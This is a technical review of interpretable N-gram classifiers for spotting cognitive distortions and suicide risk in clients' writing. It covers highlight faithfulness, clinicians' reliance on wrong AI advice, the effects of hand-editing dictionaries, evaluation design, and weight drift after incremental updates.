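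*Archetypes and Entropy* describes a program that reached an unweighted recall of 0.906, partly by comparing posts with typical statements of suicide risk. This recall is measured with BERTScore, which gives credit for partial similarity and can be high even for unrelated texts, so it does not mean that the program found 90.6% of the passages. In *Integrating supervised extractive and generative language models for suicide risk evidence summarization*, Tanaka and Fukazawa combined a list of suicide-risk words with sentences that a BERT-based model had rated as high-risk.

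On the 13 posts that both students marked, their highlights overlapped almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.96. The annotators of cognitive distortions agreed far less often, perhaps because they had to reach the conclusion themselves, while the students were given the risk level. Finding phrases that support "severe risk" is easier than deciding whether the risk is severe. A program given the wrong risk level would probably find supporting phrases for that level too, but the task doesn't test this.

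*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which programs had to find both maladaptive evidence and adaptive evidence, such as signs of coping, and separately rate the writer's well-being from 1 to 10. The programs were not given a conclusion to support. In the 94 test posts, annotators marked 171 maladaptive passages and 145 adaptive ones. A dictionary of distortions is not designed to find the adaptive passages, which made up nearly half of the total.

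Tseriotou and colleagues ranked the programs by recall because they considered it worse to miss evidence than to highlight too much. This makes sense for comparing programs, but a therapist has to read the extra highlights.

In *From Span Extraction to Classification*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues trained models to find the distorted passage in the patient texts that Kolonin and Arinicheva used. The best model marked exactly the same words as the annotators in 78.5% of cases. Naming the distortion was much harder, and the best F1, weighted by the number of texts per category, was 0.33 when a language model read the whole text and 0.46 when it read only the extracted passage. Extraction also raised the F1 of a logistic regression on word counts from 0.23 to 0.31. An N-gram classifier might therefore benefit from a separate program that first removes unrelated sentences.

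A model can highlight a relevant passage and still give it the wrong label. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, the writer sees a light flickering, thinks someone is there and cannot sleep. The model extracted this passage but labelled it personalization, while the annotators had labelled it magnification. A therapist who only checked whether the highlight looked relevant would miss the error.

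In another example, the model extracted the writer's statements about being confident and not shy, and correctly classified them as labeling. It left out the writer's remark about pushing away people who like them, which a therapist might well find more important.

### Persuasive highlights and faithful highlights

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its result. Suppose a model detects the fallacy of fairness in a post about a parking fine because of the word "ticket". Highlighting "ticket" would be faithful but unconvincing. Highlighting "this is so unfair" would persuade more readers but hide the model's mistake of relying on "ticket".

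Metzner and colleagues use two measures of faithfulness, which compare the model's probability p for the full text with its probability for parts of the text:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlight alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the highlight))

For example, if a model gives mind reading a probability of 0.90 for a full message, 0.85 for the highlighted phrase alone and 0.30 for the rest, sufficiency is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. The highlighted phrase alone produces nearly the same probability as the full message, and removing it lowers the probability substantially.

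An N-gram classifier can do very well on both measures if the display highlights every match, but it may do badly if the display shows only a few. Suppose that eight separate bigrams, each with a weight of 0.30, match in a 20-token message. Kolonin and Arinicheva's formula gives a score of 0.70. If the display highlights three of the bigrams and a therapist deletes them, the other five still produce a score of 0.68, well above a threshold of 0.60. The three highlighted bigrams contributed to the score, but the model would have flagged the message without them. The display should therefore show how many other matches there were and how much they contributed.

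In Phan and colleagues' design, the final classifier reads only the extracted passage. This makes the classification step automatically faithful, because nothing outside the passage can influence the label. The reader still can't see why the language model extracted that passage instead of another.

Experts' highlights can also be used to train a model, but they may help less than additional labelled documents. Metzner and colleagues tested this on cancer pathology reports, using 96,679 short passages that specialists had marked as the reason for a diagnosis. One of their two models had a macro F1 of 0.567 when trained on reports alone, 0.571 with the passages added, and 0.611 with the same number of additional labelled reports instead. They recommend labelling more documents if accuracy is the goal.

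That advice may not apply to therapists, because the comparison counted passages and reports instead of hours of work. A therapist who has already read a diary entry to label it may need only a few more seconds to mark the relevant sentence.

### Whether readers catch the model's mistakes

Two experiments from before today's language models cast doubt on the idea that people who can see how a model works will be able to notice when it goes wrong.

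*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's price was far too high. Participants who saw the bathroom weight could have spotted the error from it, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than those who did not see it.

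The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. These participants corrected the price more, and among them, those who saw the weights no longer did significantly worse. The disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before seeing the model.

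Visible weights did help the researchers design the test, because they could work out in advance which apartments the model would overprice. An auditor does something similar. Someone who reads a dictionary to look for faults may find many that they would overlook while reading a client's message.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, most of them in psychiatry. The clinicians chose drugs for invented patients, with or without a simulated recommendation. Experts had rated each drug as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best) for each patient, and accuracy was the average rating of the drugs the clinicians chose.

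| Recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong, all versions | 0.299 |
| Wrong, without an explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |

Wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even when shown with four facts, which resemble highlighted evidence. Accuracy with the four facts was significantly lower than with no recommendation. The facts may not have reduced accuracy further, because the difference between 0.262 with them and 0.298 with a wrong recommendation alone could easily be due to chance.

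The figures also give a rough estimate of how much advice can be wrong before it does more harm than good. Correct recommendations raised accuracy by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, and wrong ones lowered it by 0.058, so the break-even point is about 32% wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a similar result from a 2025 experiment with 223 dermatologists. Accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with wrong advice, which puts the break-even point at about 30%.

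At least half of the detections by Kolonin and Arinicheva's model are wrong, which is well past that point. If therapists reacted to its highlights as these clinicians reacted to advice, they would do slightly better without the highlights. But the tasks are very different, and a therapist who knows the client may find it easy to dismiss a false detection of mind reading.

### A test with underlined clinical notes

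Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a display much like that of an N-gram classifier. Their tool uses a language model to find and underline sentences in a child's notes that match diagnostic criteria for autism. It then applies a fixed rule to suggest a diagnosis based on the number of criteria met.

Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten trainees each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the tool. They were right in 57% of decisions with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that was not significant. The results depended on their training and on whether the tool was right:

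| Correct decisions | Without the tool | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 13 of 20 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Trained clinicians | 15 of 22 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The trainees' failure in all four decisions is worrying, but the tool was wrong about only two children, whose cases may have been harder. For one of them, called River, Leroy and colleagues report results with and without the tool. They had mistakenly left a sentence in River's notes stating that the child had autism, while the tool suggested the opposite. Trainees were right in three of four decisions without the tool and in neither of two with it. Trained clinicians did better with the tool, getting two of four decisions right, compared with neither of two without it. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

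The participants' confidence was no lower when the tool was wrong. It averaged 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.31 when the tool was right.

Other studies suggest that experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites research on skin diagnosis in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A clinic should therefore be especially careful about giving highlights to trainees.

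Clinicians' stated trust in advice is a poor guide to whether they follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. High ratings like those for the narratives in the psychosis study are therefore weak evidence that a display is safe. Narratives are a particular concern because, according to earlier findings cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent.

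Explanations do help in some experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes another in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the case in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples. This is encouraging for highlights, which also point to the case itself. It is unclear whether therapists would benefit in the same way when reading about distorted thoughts, where there is often no definite right answer.

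### What to show beside a highlight

Suppose a client writes, "My father always said I will fail, but I passed." If "will fail" is listed as a catastrophizing phrase with a weight of 1, Kolonin and Arinicheva's model scores the sentence 0.62 and flags it at a threshold of 0.60. A therapist who sees only "catastrophizing: will fail" could easily think the client expects to fail. A better display would add several things, though few of them have been tested on clinicians.

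The most obvious addition is the surrounding text, which here shows that the prediction was the father's and did not come true. Clinicians liked the narratives in the psychosis study, which drew on the sentences before and after the key one. But Fong and colleagues did not test whether this context led to better judgments.

The display should also show categories whose scores fell just short of the threshold. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, clinicians always saw the five top-ranked drugs with their scores, and wrong recommendations still lowered accuracy. Since nobody saw the top recommendation alone, the experiment can't show whether the list helped.

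Counter-evidence, such as "I passed", is harder to provide because a dictionary of distortions doesn't contain it. Someone would have to build a second dictionary of balanced or hopeful statements, perhaps starting from the adaptive passages in the 2025 shared task. In Leroy and colleagues' study, some participants asked for the tool to identify features not associated with autism. In the psychosis study, the colored text and symptom charts used a second color for words or symptoms that pointed away from high risk. Clinicians only rated how interpretable these displays were, so the effect of the second color on their judgment is unknown.

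Showing uncertainty has more support. Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which explicit signs of uncertainty helped people trust AI predictions appropriately, and they plan to add such signs to their tool. How uncertainty is shown matters, because the slider that made the tool stricter or more lenient confused some of their participants. For an N-gram classifier, a sentence such as "therapists judged 30 of the last 100 alerts like this one correct" would be clearer than a score of 0.62.

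A general warning may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 175 students played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease, and those who were warned that the AI could be wrong were less likely to adopt its bias. It is unclear whether a warning would still work on a therapist who has seen it every day for a year.

Researchers have also tested ways to make people think before they accept advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2021 study in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to review the case deliberately. An interface can do this by asking for the user's own judgment first, but wrong advice made the dermatologists less accurate even though they had already given their own answers. A therapist can reasonably judge one diary entry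 before seeing the program's output, but having to judge thousands of messages this way defeats the purpose of a screening program.

Warnings about unusual cases worked in the apartment experiment, but the researchers wrote them for apartments they already knew were unusual. A real system would have to detect such cases automatically. An N-gram classifier could use a simple rule to warn the reader when "not", "said" or a quotation mark appears near a match. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the model's weights until the user asks for them, but did not test this.

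A clinic testing any of these displays would have to include wrong detections on purpose, as Jacobs and colleagues did with their recommendations. It could give therapists the same messages with different displays and count how many false detections they accept and how many correct ones they reject. It would need both counts because a display that makes therapists distrust every highlight would also stop them from accepting false ones.

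## What happens when people edit a model by hand

Kolonin and Arinicheva's "cleaned" model is the most fully documented example of an edited N-gram classifier for cognitive distortions. Its macro F1 is 0.58, against 0.38 for their best unedited model, and they recommend it for practical use. The comparison is misleading because the cleaned model had an advantage in the test that was unrelated to editing.

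### How the cleaned model came about

Kolonin and Arinicheva changed the model in four steps. First, they took the three best unweighted models from their training runs and kept only the entries that all three contained, calling the result the "joint" model. This should remove phrases that only one model picked up by chance, but the three sets of training texts overlapped heavily. Each run set aside a different fifth of the texts, so any two training sets shared three-quarters of their texts, and half of each set was common to all three. A single text in that common half could put "left leg" into all three dictionaries.

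Second, they read the remaining entries and deleted those that were clearly off-topic, such as "the bus", "left leg" and "my mother". They kept anything doubtful. Even so, they deleted about 90% of each dictionary on average, so comparing the three models had left most of the noise in place.

Third, they added the phrases they had obtained from ChatGPT and the expert list of Bathina and colleagues. Fourth, they removed duplicates and wrote out variants for gender and tense. They list eight forms of "she lies", including "he has lied" and "they have lied" but not "she has lied". This is probably a shortened example, but if the dictionary had the same gap, a client's score would depend on whether they were complaining about a man or a woman.

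The two researchers did all the editing themselves, so even a reliable score would only show what a model's developers can achieve. A therapist who had never seen the program might do better or worse.

### Why 0.58 does not measure the benefit of editing

Kolonin and Arinicheva scored several versions on the same dataset, but under different conditions:

| Version | Macro F1 | Were the test texts kept separate? |
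|---|---|---|
| Learned, without weights | 0.31 | Yes |
| Learned, with weights | 0.38 | Yes |
| Learned, without weights | 0.41 | No, also used for tuning |
| Learned, with weights | 0.44 | No, also used for tuning |
| Joint, before hand editing | 0.68 | No, also used for learning |
| Cleaned, after hand editing | 0.58 | No, also used for learning |

They attribute the joint model's 0.68 to data leakage, meaning that information from the test texts got into the model. Each text that one run kept for testing was a training text in the other two. If it contained "left leg" and had the label personalization, those two runs could learn "left leg" as an entry for personalization. One other such text in the first run's training data was then enough for the phrase to enter the joint dictionary, where it would help the model classify the test text correctly.

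The cleaned model started from the joint dictionaries, and Kolonin and Arinicheva scored it on the same three test splits. Their warning about leakage therefore also applies to the 0.58, though they do not repeat it there. Deleting 90% of the entries must have removed some of the leaked information, but the test texts had still influenced the selection of the entries that remained.

Only the joint model and the cleaned one can be compared on equal terms, and the cleaned model scored 0.10 lower. The joint model may have memorized phrases from the test texts, in which case deleting them should lower its score. It is equally possible that some of the deleted entries were useful. The drop therefore doesn't show that the editing did harm, and separating the two explanations would require texts that none of the three runs had used.

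The score also combines the effects of all the changes, so the deletions might have helped while the ChatGPT phrases did harm, or the other way round. Scoring the model on held-out texts after each step would have shown which changes helped.

### Deleting an entry can expose others

Deletion looks like the safest edit, but it can make a model detect more, because longer entries hide the shorter ones inside them. Suppose that a model has a dictionary of positive language containing "not a bad thing" and a dictionary of negative language containing "bad thing" and "bad", all with a weight of 1. For the sentence "It is not a bad thing.", the scoring formula gives these results:

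| Deleted entries | Entry that matches | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "not a bad thing" | 0.88 | 0 |
| "not a bad thing" | "bad thing" | 0 | 0.74 |
| "not a bad thing" and "bad thing" | "bad" | 0 | 0.59 |

Deleting the long entry makes "bad thing" count, so the model now classifies a mildly positive remark as negative. "Bad thing" still overrides "bad", which counts only if someone deletes "bad thing" as well.

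The same can happen with the entries that Kolonin and Arinicheva deleted. If an editor removes "my mother" but leaves "mother" in the dictionary, every "my mother" in a client's diary will now match "mother". An editor should therefore search the dictionary for any shorter entries inside a phrase before deleting it.

The effect of deleting a phrase also depends on whether the phrase is in another dictionary. Suppose "never mind" is an entry for both overgeneralization and mental filtering, and "never" is an entry for overgeneralization. If the editor deletes "never mind" from the overgeneralization dictionary only, the program still finds it for mental filtering and marks both words as used, so neither the phrase nor the "never" in it counts toward overgeneralization. If the editor deletes it from both dictionaries, that "never" starts to count.

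Editors also risk deleting entries that look irrelevant but are informative. In an example from Qu, Arguello and Wang, the word "problems" is a sign of a positive product review, perhaps because satisfied customers write "no problems". "My mother" may be a similar case. It names a person instead of a way of thinking, but people often write about what they imagine their mothers think of them. Editors should read some of the texts that contain such an entry before deleting it.

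### Adding and moving entries

The main danger of adding entries is false alarms, especially in an unweighted model, where every phrase has a weight of 1. The expert list includes "I am a" under labeling. With that weight, this entry alone gives the sentence "I am a nurse, and I worked the late shift at the hospital last night" a labeling score of 0.64, enough to flag it at a threshold of 0.60. In a weighted model, the entry would raise the score less. If only a fifth of the training texts containing "I am a" were marked as labeling, its weight would be 0.20 and the sentence would score 0.33.

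Phrases that never occur in the training texts have no such counts, so someone has to choose their weights. This may be true of many phrases that ChatGPT suggests or a therapist recalls. A cautious editor could give them a low weight at first and revise it once they have matched enough real texts.

Grammatical variants can bring in new meanings. "They lied" may simply report something that happened, and "she lies" also matches "she lies awake". Each variant may match a few more true cases but needs its own check.

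Moving an entry to another category changes the results for both. Kolonin and Arinicheva point out that "I am" can be part of "I am responsible" (personalization), "I am a" (labeling) or a statement with no distortion. An editor who moves "I am" to another dictionary because of one wrong detection is likely to cause new errors there. Adding a longer phrase, such as "I am responsible", is often the better correction.

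### Correlated entries and new weights

Entries that often occur together can make a model count the same evidence twice. The priority rule prevents this for nested phrases but not for neighboring ones. If a bigram model contains both "she does" and "not believe", the phrase "she does not believe" matches both entries. An editor who deletes only one of them may be surprised that the program still reports mind reading.

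In a logistic regression, correlated entries usually split the weight. Suppose that "worthless" has a weight of 0.7, "feel worthless" has 0.8 and the constant is −2. "I feel worthless" contains both, so its total is −0.5 and its probability is 38%. If an editor deletes "feel worthless" as redundant, the probability drops to 21%, although the remaining word expresses the same thing. The opposite mistake is to add "feel worthless" at 1.5 because it seems as important as "worthless", which already has a weight of 1.5. The probability then rises from 38% to 73% with no new evidence.

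Refitting, in which the program relearns the weights with the edited list of entries, corrects both mistakes. It can also change weights that the editor never touched or replace one that a clinician set on purpose, so the team has to decide before refitting which weights to hold constant and which to let change.

Deleting an entry from Kolonin and Arinicheva's model doesn't change the other weights. However, they found that the inclusion and detection thresholds compensate for each other, so a model with fewer entries generally needs a lower detection threshold. After someone deletes 90% of a dictionary, most texts will have fewer matches, and the model could miss many true cases if the detection threshold stays the same. The editing would then appear to have failed even if every deletion was right.

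### Fewer false alarms, more missed cases

Most deletions raise precision but lower recall. Suppose that 200 texts contain catastrophizing and the model flags 300 texts, 120 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.40 and its recall is 0.60. Of the 300 flagged texts, 50 are flagged only because of one entry, and just 10 of those are correct. Deleting that entry removes 40 false alarms but misses 10 more texts that contain catastrophizing. Precision rises to 0.44, recall falls to 0.55, and F1 rises only from 0.48 to 0.49. Whether the deletion is worthwhile depends on what happens after a detection, which F1 does not take into account.

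Raising the detection threshold also trades recall for precision, without any editing. With Kolonin and Arinicheva's weighted model, a threshold of 0.50 gave perfect recall, while half of the distortions reached perfect precision only at 0.70 or above. To justify the work, an edit should therefore give better precision than the unedited model at the same recall. Comparing the edited and unedited models only at a threshold of 0.60 can easily make an edit look like an improvement when it has only made the model stricter.

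### Experiments with people who edit text classifiers

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment most favorable to hand editing. Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. The program started with only ten labelled messages and used naive Bayes, a method that scores each topic by multiplying the probabilities of the message's words in that topic.

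The 37 people in the control group could only label more messages. The other 40 used EluciDebug, a version that also showed the words behind each decision and let users add words, remove them or change their importance by dragging a bar. On average, each of these users added about 35 words, removed 8 and changed importance 18 times. EluciDebug is based on *explanatory debugging*, which was the first approach to use explanations explicitly in this kind of interactive training, according to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022).

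| | Editors | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program (maximum 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

When the researchers limited the classifiers to a short list of words, the editors' classifiers were clearly better. The control group's were better when they could use every word, because that group spent its half hour labelling and got through almost four times as many messages as the editors, who spent most of theirs editing.

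This result may not hold for therapists. People can tell a hockey message from a baseball message in seconds, whereas labelling a distortion takes longer and trained annotators often disagree. That would make editing more attractive in a clinic. But editing would also be harder, because the words that distinguish mind reading from a justified suspicion are much harder to name than words about hockey.

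Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, got a less encouraging result with more experienced people. Their 25 participants had taken a machine learning course or built models themselves. Each edited a classifier that told positive film reviews from negative ones, using about 6,460 N-grams of up to three words learned from 400 reviews. The participants saw the 56 most informative N-grams one at a time and decided whether to keep or remove each. For every decision, the screen showed the model's F1 with and without the N-gram on a development set of 100 other reviews. The participants removed 28 of the 56 on average.

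On the 100 development reviews that participants used to check their edits, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so they could see their model improving. On 2,500 reviews they had not seen, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Wu and colleagues report that this drop was not statistically significant, but the standard deviation they give (0.019 across 25 people) would normally make a drop of this size significant, so the edits may have made the model worse. The improvement did not carry over to new reviews because the participants had adapted the model to the 100 they were checking it on.

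The participants gave about three times as much weight to how positive or negative a word was as to the F1 scores on the screen, but this did not protect them from misleading scores. Clinicians may well behave similarly and delete what looks wrong to them, regardless of the scores.

Wu and colleagues then simulated such editing 97,200 times with different datasets, algorithms and decision rules. On average, editing helped slightly with 500 labelled texts, made no clear difference with 1,000 and did slight harm with 5,000. This helps to reconcile the two experiments. The model in the hockey study was trained on only ten labelled messages, so people's knowledge could improve it a great deal. A clinic with few labelled texts is in a similar position. Kolonin and Arinicheva's dataset is somewhere in between, with about 1,600 training texts in each run but only 126 to 295 texts per distortion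 in the whole dataset.

The source of the test texts matters as well. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people or simulations used explanations to correct language models. In one, crowd workers looked at explanations for ten decisions by a topic classifier and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this for three rounds, and the model did better on new texts after each one. The training data were full of accidental clues, such as the punctuation habits of the people who wrote most about one topic.

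An accidental clue helps a model only on texts from the same source as its training data. For example, deleting "ticket" from the dictionary for the fallacy of fairness would probably lower the score on other texts by the crowd workers in Shickel and colleagues' study, but might raise it on messages from a clinic. A good deletion can therefore look bad on a held-out set from the original source, and the only way to find out is to test the edited model on texts from the place where the service will use it.

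Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also report that people tend to correct the few entries that surprise them most and ignore the rest, and that laypeople in particular are poor at adjusting weights by the right amount. A therapist could reasonably be asked whether an entry belongs in a dictionary, but a calculation from labelled texts is a better way to choose between a weight of 0.3 and 0.5.

Four of the 15 studies used simulated feedback instead of people, and the tasks the review describes include sorting e-mail, recognizing spam and judging product reviews. The findings about overfitting should carry over to clinical text, because anyone who repeatedly checks a model on the same small set of examples runs the same risk. The sizes of the gains and losses will probably differ.

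Editors also can't judge the result by how much they trust the model afterwards. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite one study in which the chance to give feedback restored people's trust in a poor model, and another in which giving feedback lowered trust whether or not the model improved.

### Physicians who edited risk models

Clinicians have edited models of another kind. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, introduce GAM Changer, a program for editing generalized additive models. These models add up a separate contribution from each feature, much as an N-gram classifier adds up its entries:

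g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a curve that converts one feature, such as a patient's temperature, into points for or against a diagnosis. The user sees the curve and can smooth, flatten or delete any part of it.

Two physicians on the research team used the program. One worked on a model that estimated whether children needed treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients. The curve for temperature had a peak at about 96°F, with no physiological reason, and a dip between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician removed both and was especially worried about dips, because the model might not flag a sick child whose temperature was in that range.

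The second model estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive care. The team removed this effect because a hospital that used the model for admissions might otherwise have sent asthma patients home. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. This edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but the model now wrongly classified two more of the 28 affected patients as high-risk. A disproportionate number of the 28 were women.

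These cases show that physicians can find implausible patterns in a readable model and give medical reasons for changing them. Whether the edited models were better for patients remains unknown, because there was no control group and the team observed the effects of its edits on 5,000 patients drawn from the training data. The physicians also had firmer knowledge to rely on than psychotherapy offers. Physiology clearly establishes whether 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, while no comparable body of knowledge settles how strongly "always" indicates overgeneralization. The sepsis model did include 83 keywords, such as "pain" and "fever", from short descriptions of why the children had come to hospital, but the edits Wang and colleagues describe all concern measurements.

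Seven data scientists also tried GAM Changer on a model for loans. All gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since applicants with almost no debt may have no experience with loans. Two of the five changed it anyway, one because they wanted a simpler relationship and the other because they did not want to punish people for having no debt. Therapists would probably disagree at least as often about a phrase like "I have to".

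*EXMOS* (2024) reports one experiment with 70 health professionals and another with 30. Participants steered a prediction model by correcting problems in its training data, either by hand or with automatic corrections, as *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023) describes. The experiments compared explanations of the data, explanations of the model and both together. They are relevant to a clinic that wants its staff to correct wrong labels, but they did not test whether professionals can improve a model by changing its weights or entries.

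### How to test an edit

Suppose a therapist wants to delete "my mother" from the dictionary for mind reading. The first step is to write down the reason and the expected effect. The note might read, "This phrase names a person, not a way of thinking. Of the 40 texts that contain it, 5 are labeled mind reading. I expect fewer false alarms. I would delete 'mother' too." Writing down the prediction makes it harder to invent a justification once the results are in. GAM Changer helps keep such a record because it saves every edit with a time and a comment, and it lets users return to any earlier version.

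A second therapist should then read a random selection of texts that contain the entry and judge it without seeing the first therapist's reason. If the two disagree, the texts may show why. Perhaps one of them works with teenagers, who usually write "my mother" when they are guessing what she thinks.

The team needs two sets of labelled texts. It can look at the first, the development set, as often as it likes to find errors and choose a new threshold. The second is a fresh held-out set, ideally from the clinic where therapists will use the model. Once the team makes further edits based on errors in the held-out set, that set becomes another development set, and the next version needs new held-out texts. To save texts, the team can test several edits together, though it should test deletions separately from additions.

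Most edits change few decisions, and only those changes affect which version makes fewer errors. Suppose that the old and new versions disagree on 18 of 1,000 held-out texts. Two therapists can label just those 18 without knowing which version flagged which text. If the new version is right in 12 cases and the old one in 6, the evidence that the edit helped is weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time if the versions were equally good. For a split of 14 to 4, the figure is about 3%.

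An evaluation should also compare the edited model with simpler alternatives, such as the old model with a different threshold or an automatic rule that deletes every entry occurring in fewer than three training texts. If the rule does as well as a therapist who spent two days reading dictionaries, the therapist's time would be better spent on labelling.

An edit to one dictionary can affect results for other categories, so each category needs its own results, but these are imprecise. Kolonin and Arinicheva's dataset has 126 texts with all-or-nothing thinking, so a test set made from a fifth of the data would contain about 25 of them. If a model detects 15 of those, its recall is 0.60, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.41 and 0.77. An apparent gain of 0.08 in recall would mean that the model detected two more texts.

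Some edits are worth making even if they lower the model's test score. The asthma pattern was accurate for the patients in the data, so a model that kept it would have scored better on similar patients. The model for the Israeli crisis chat service has the same kind of problem, since phrases about being a burden to others made the urgent label less likely. A clinician may decide that no client should get a lower risk score for writing them. The written reason is the main justification for such an edit, and the test shows how much the model's score drops as a result.

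The last check is done separately for each group of patients, such as men and women, teenagers and adults, or native and non-native speakers. Kolonin and Arinicheva could not do this because their dataset doesn't include age or gender, so a clinic would have to record this information with its clients' consent. Small groups also make this check difficult. If 100 of the 1,000 held-out texts are by teenagers, perhaps two of the 18 changed decisions will concern them, too few for any calculation. The clinic can collect more texts from teenagers, or run both versions on teenagers' unlabelled messages and have a therapist read every decision that changes.

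## What has to be checked after a model is updated

When a model is updated with new texts, an edit that passed all its tests can stop working, and so can an entry that nobody edited. Incremental updates appeal to clinics because they are quick and help the model keep up with how clients write. But they can change weights throughout a dictionary while the listed phrases stay the same, so a reader may not notice.

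### How new texts change old weights

τ-SS3, the version of SS3 that recognizes phrases, computes its weights from stored counts. As Burdisso and colleagues point out, a service can therefore add new documents without keeping the old ones or retraining the model from the start.

New texts also affect phrases they do not contain, because each phrase's local value depends on the most frequent phrase of the same length in the category:

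local value = (count of the phrase / count of the most frequent phrase)^0.455

This example uses the exponent from the published experiments. Suppose a bigram has occurred 40 times in texts by depressed users, and the most frequent bigram 4,000 times. The first bigram's ratio is 0.01 and its local value is 0.12. New texts then raise the count of the most frequent bigram to 8,000 but don't contain the first bigram. Its ratio falls to 0.005 and its local value to 0.09, a drop of about 27%. To keep its old value, it would have had to occur another 40 times.

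A drop of this size can move a phrase to the other category. Suppose the same bigram has occurred 60 times in the control texts, where the most frequent bigram has a count of 8,000. Its local value for "control" is 0.108, which is lower than its value for "depressed" before the update but higher afterwards. The published formula gives almost all the weight to the category with the higher local value, so the phrase would now count as evidence against depression.

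Whether this is an improvement depends on the new texts. If they are typical of what depressed clients write, the absence of the phrase is evidence that it matters less. But the cause may be trivial. For example, a clinic might add 16,000 intake forms under "depressed" without removing the printed questions. A bigram from the form would then have a count of 16,000, and the local value of every bigram that isn't in the forms would fall by 47%. Single words would lose much less if the forms hardly changed how common "the" is.

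That imbalance also affects which of several overlapping N-grams τ-SS3 selects. If "kill myself" had a weight of 0.30 and "kill" 0.20, a 47% drop would lower the bigram to 0.16, and τ-SS3 would select "kill" instead. A therapist would then see a different highlight for the same sentence.

Kolonin and Arinicheva's UFN weights are steadier in this respect, because each weight depends only on the texts that contain its N-gram. If "always" occurs in 40 texts, 12 of them labelled as overgeneralization, adding ten texts with both the word and the label raises its weight from 0.30 to 0.44. Entries that don't occur in the new texts keep their weights, but their effect can still change because a new four-word entry takes priority over the shorter entries inside it.

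There is little evidence on how incremental training affects accuracy in practice. Burdisso and colleagues designed SS3 to learn incrementally, but in their first paper on it they tested only incremental classification, in which a trained model reads a person's posts as they arrive. They explain that they had comparison data only for that task. Their results come from a model trained once on a fixed collection, so they don't show how well it would perform after repeated updates.

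Discarding the old documents protects clients' privacy but makes mistakes harder to undo. If a batch of texts has the wrong labels, a service can subtract that batch's counts only if it still has the texts. Saving a copy of the counts before each update solves this without keeping any client's full text, although rare three-word phrases can also be revealing.

### Rare phrases and pruning

Pruning deletes N-grams with a count of 10 or less after every million words, so phrases that never exceed that rate never stay in the dictionary, however serious they are. A phrase that occurs 11 times within one million words stays permanently, because counts never go down. One user can cause this by pasting the same song lyric into 11 posts. Pruning is therefore more likely to keep phrases that occur in bursts than phrases that many people use occasionally.

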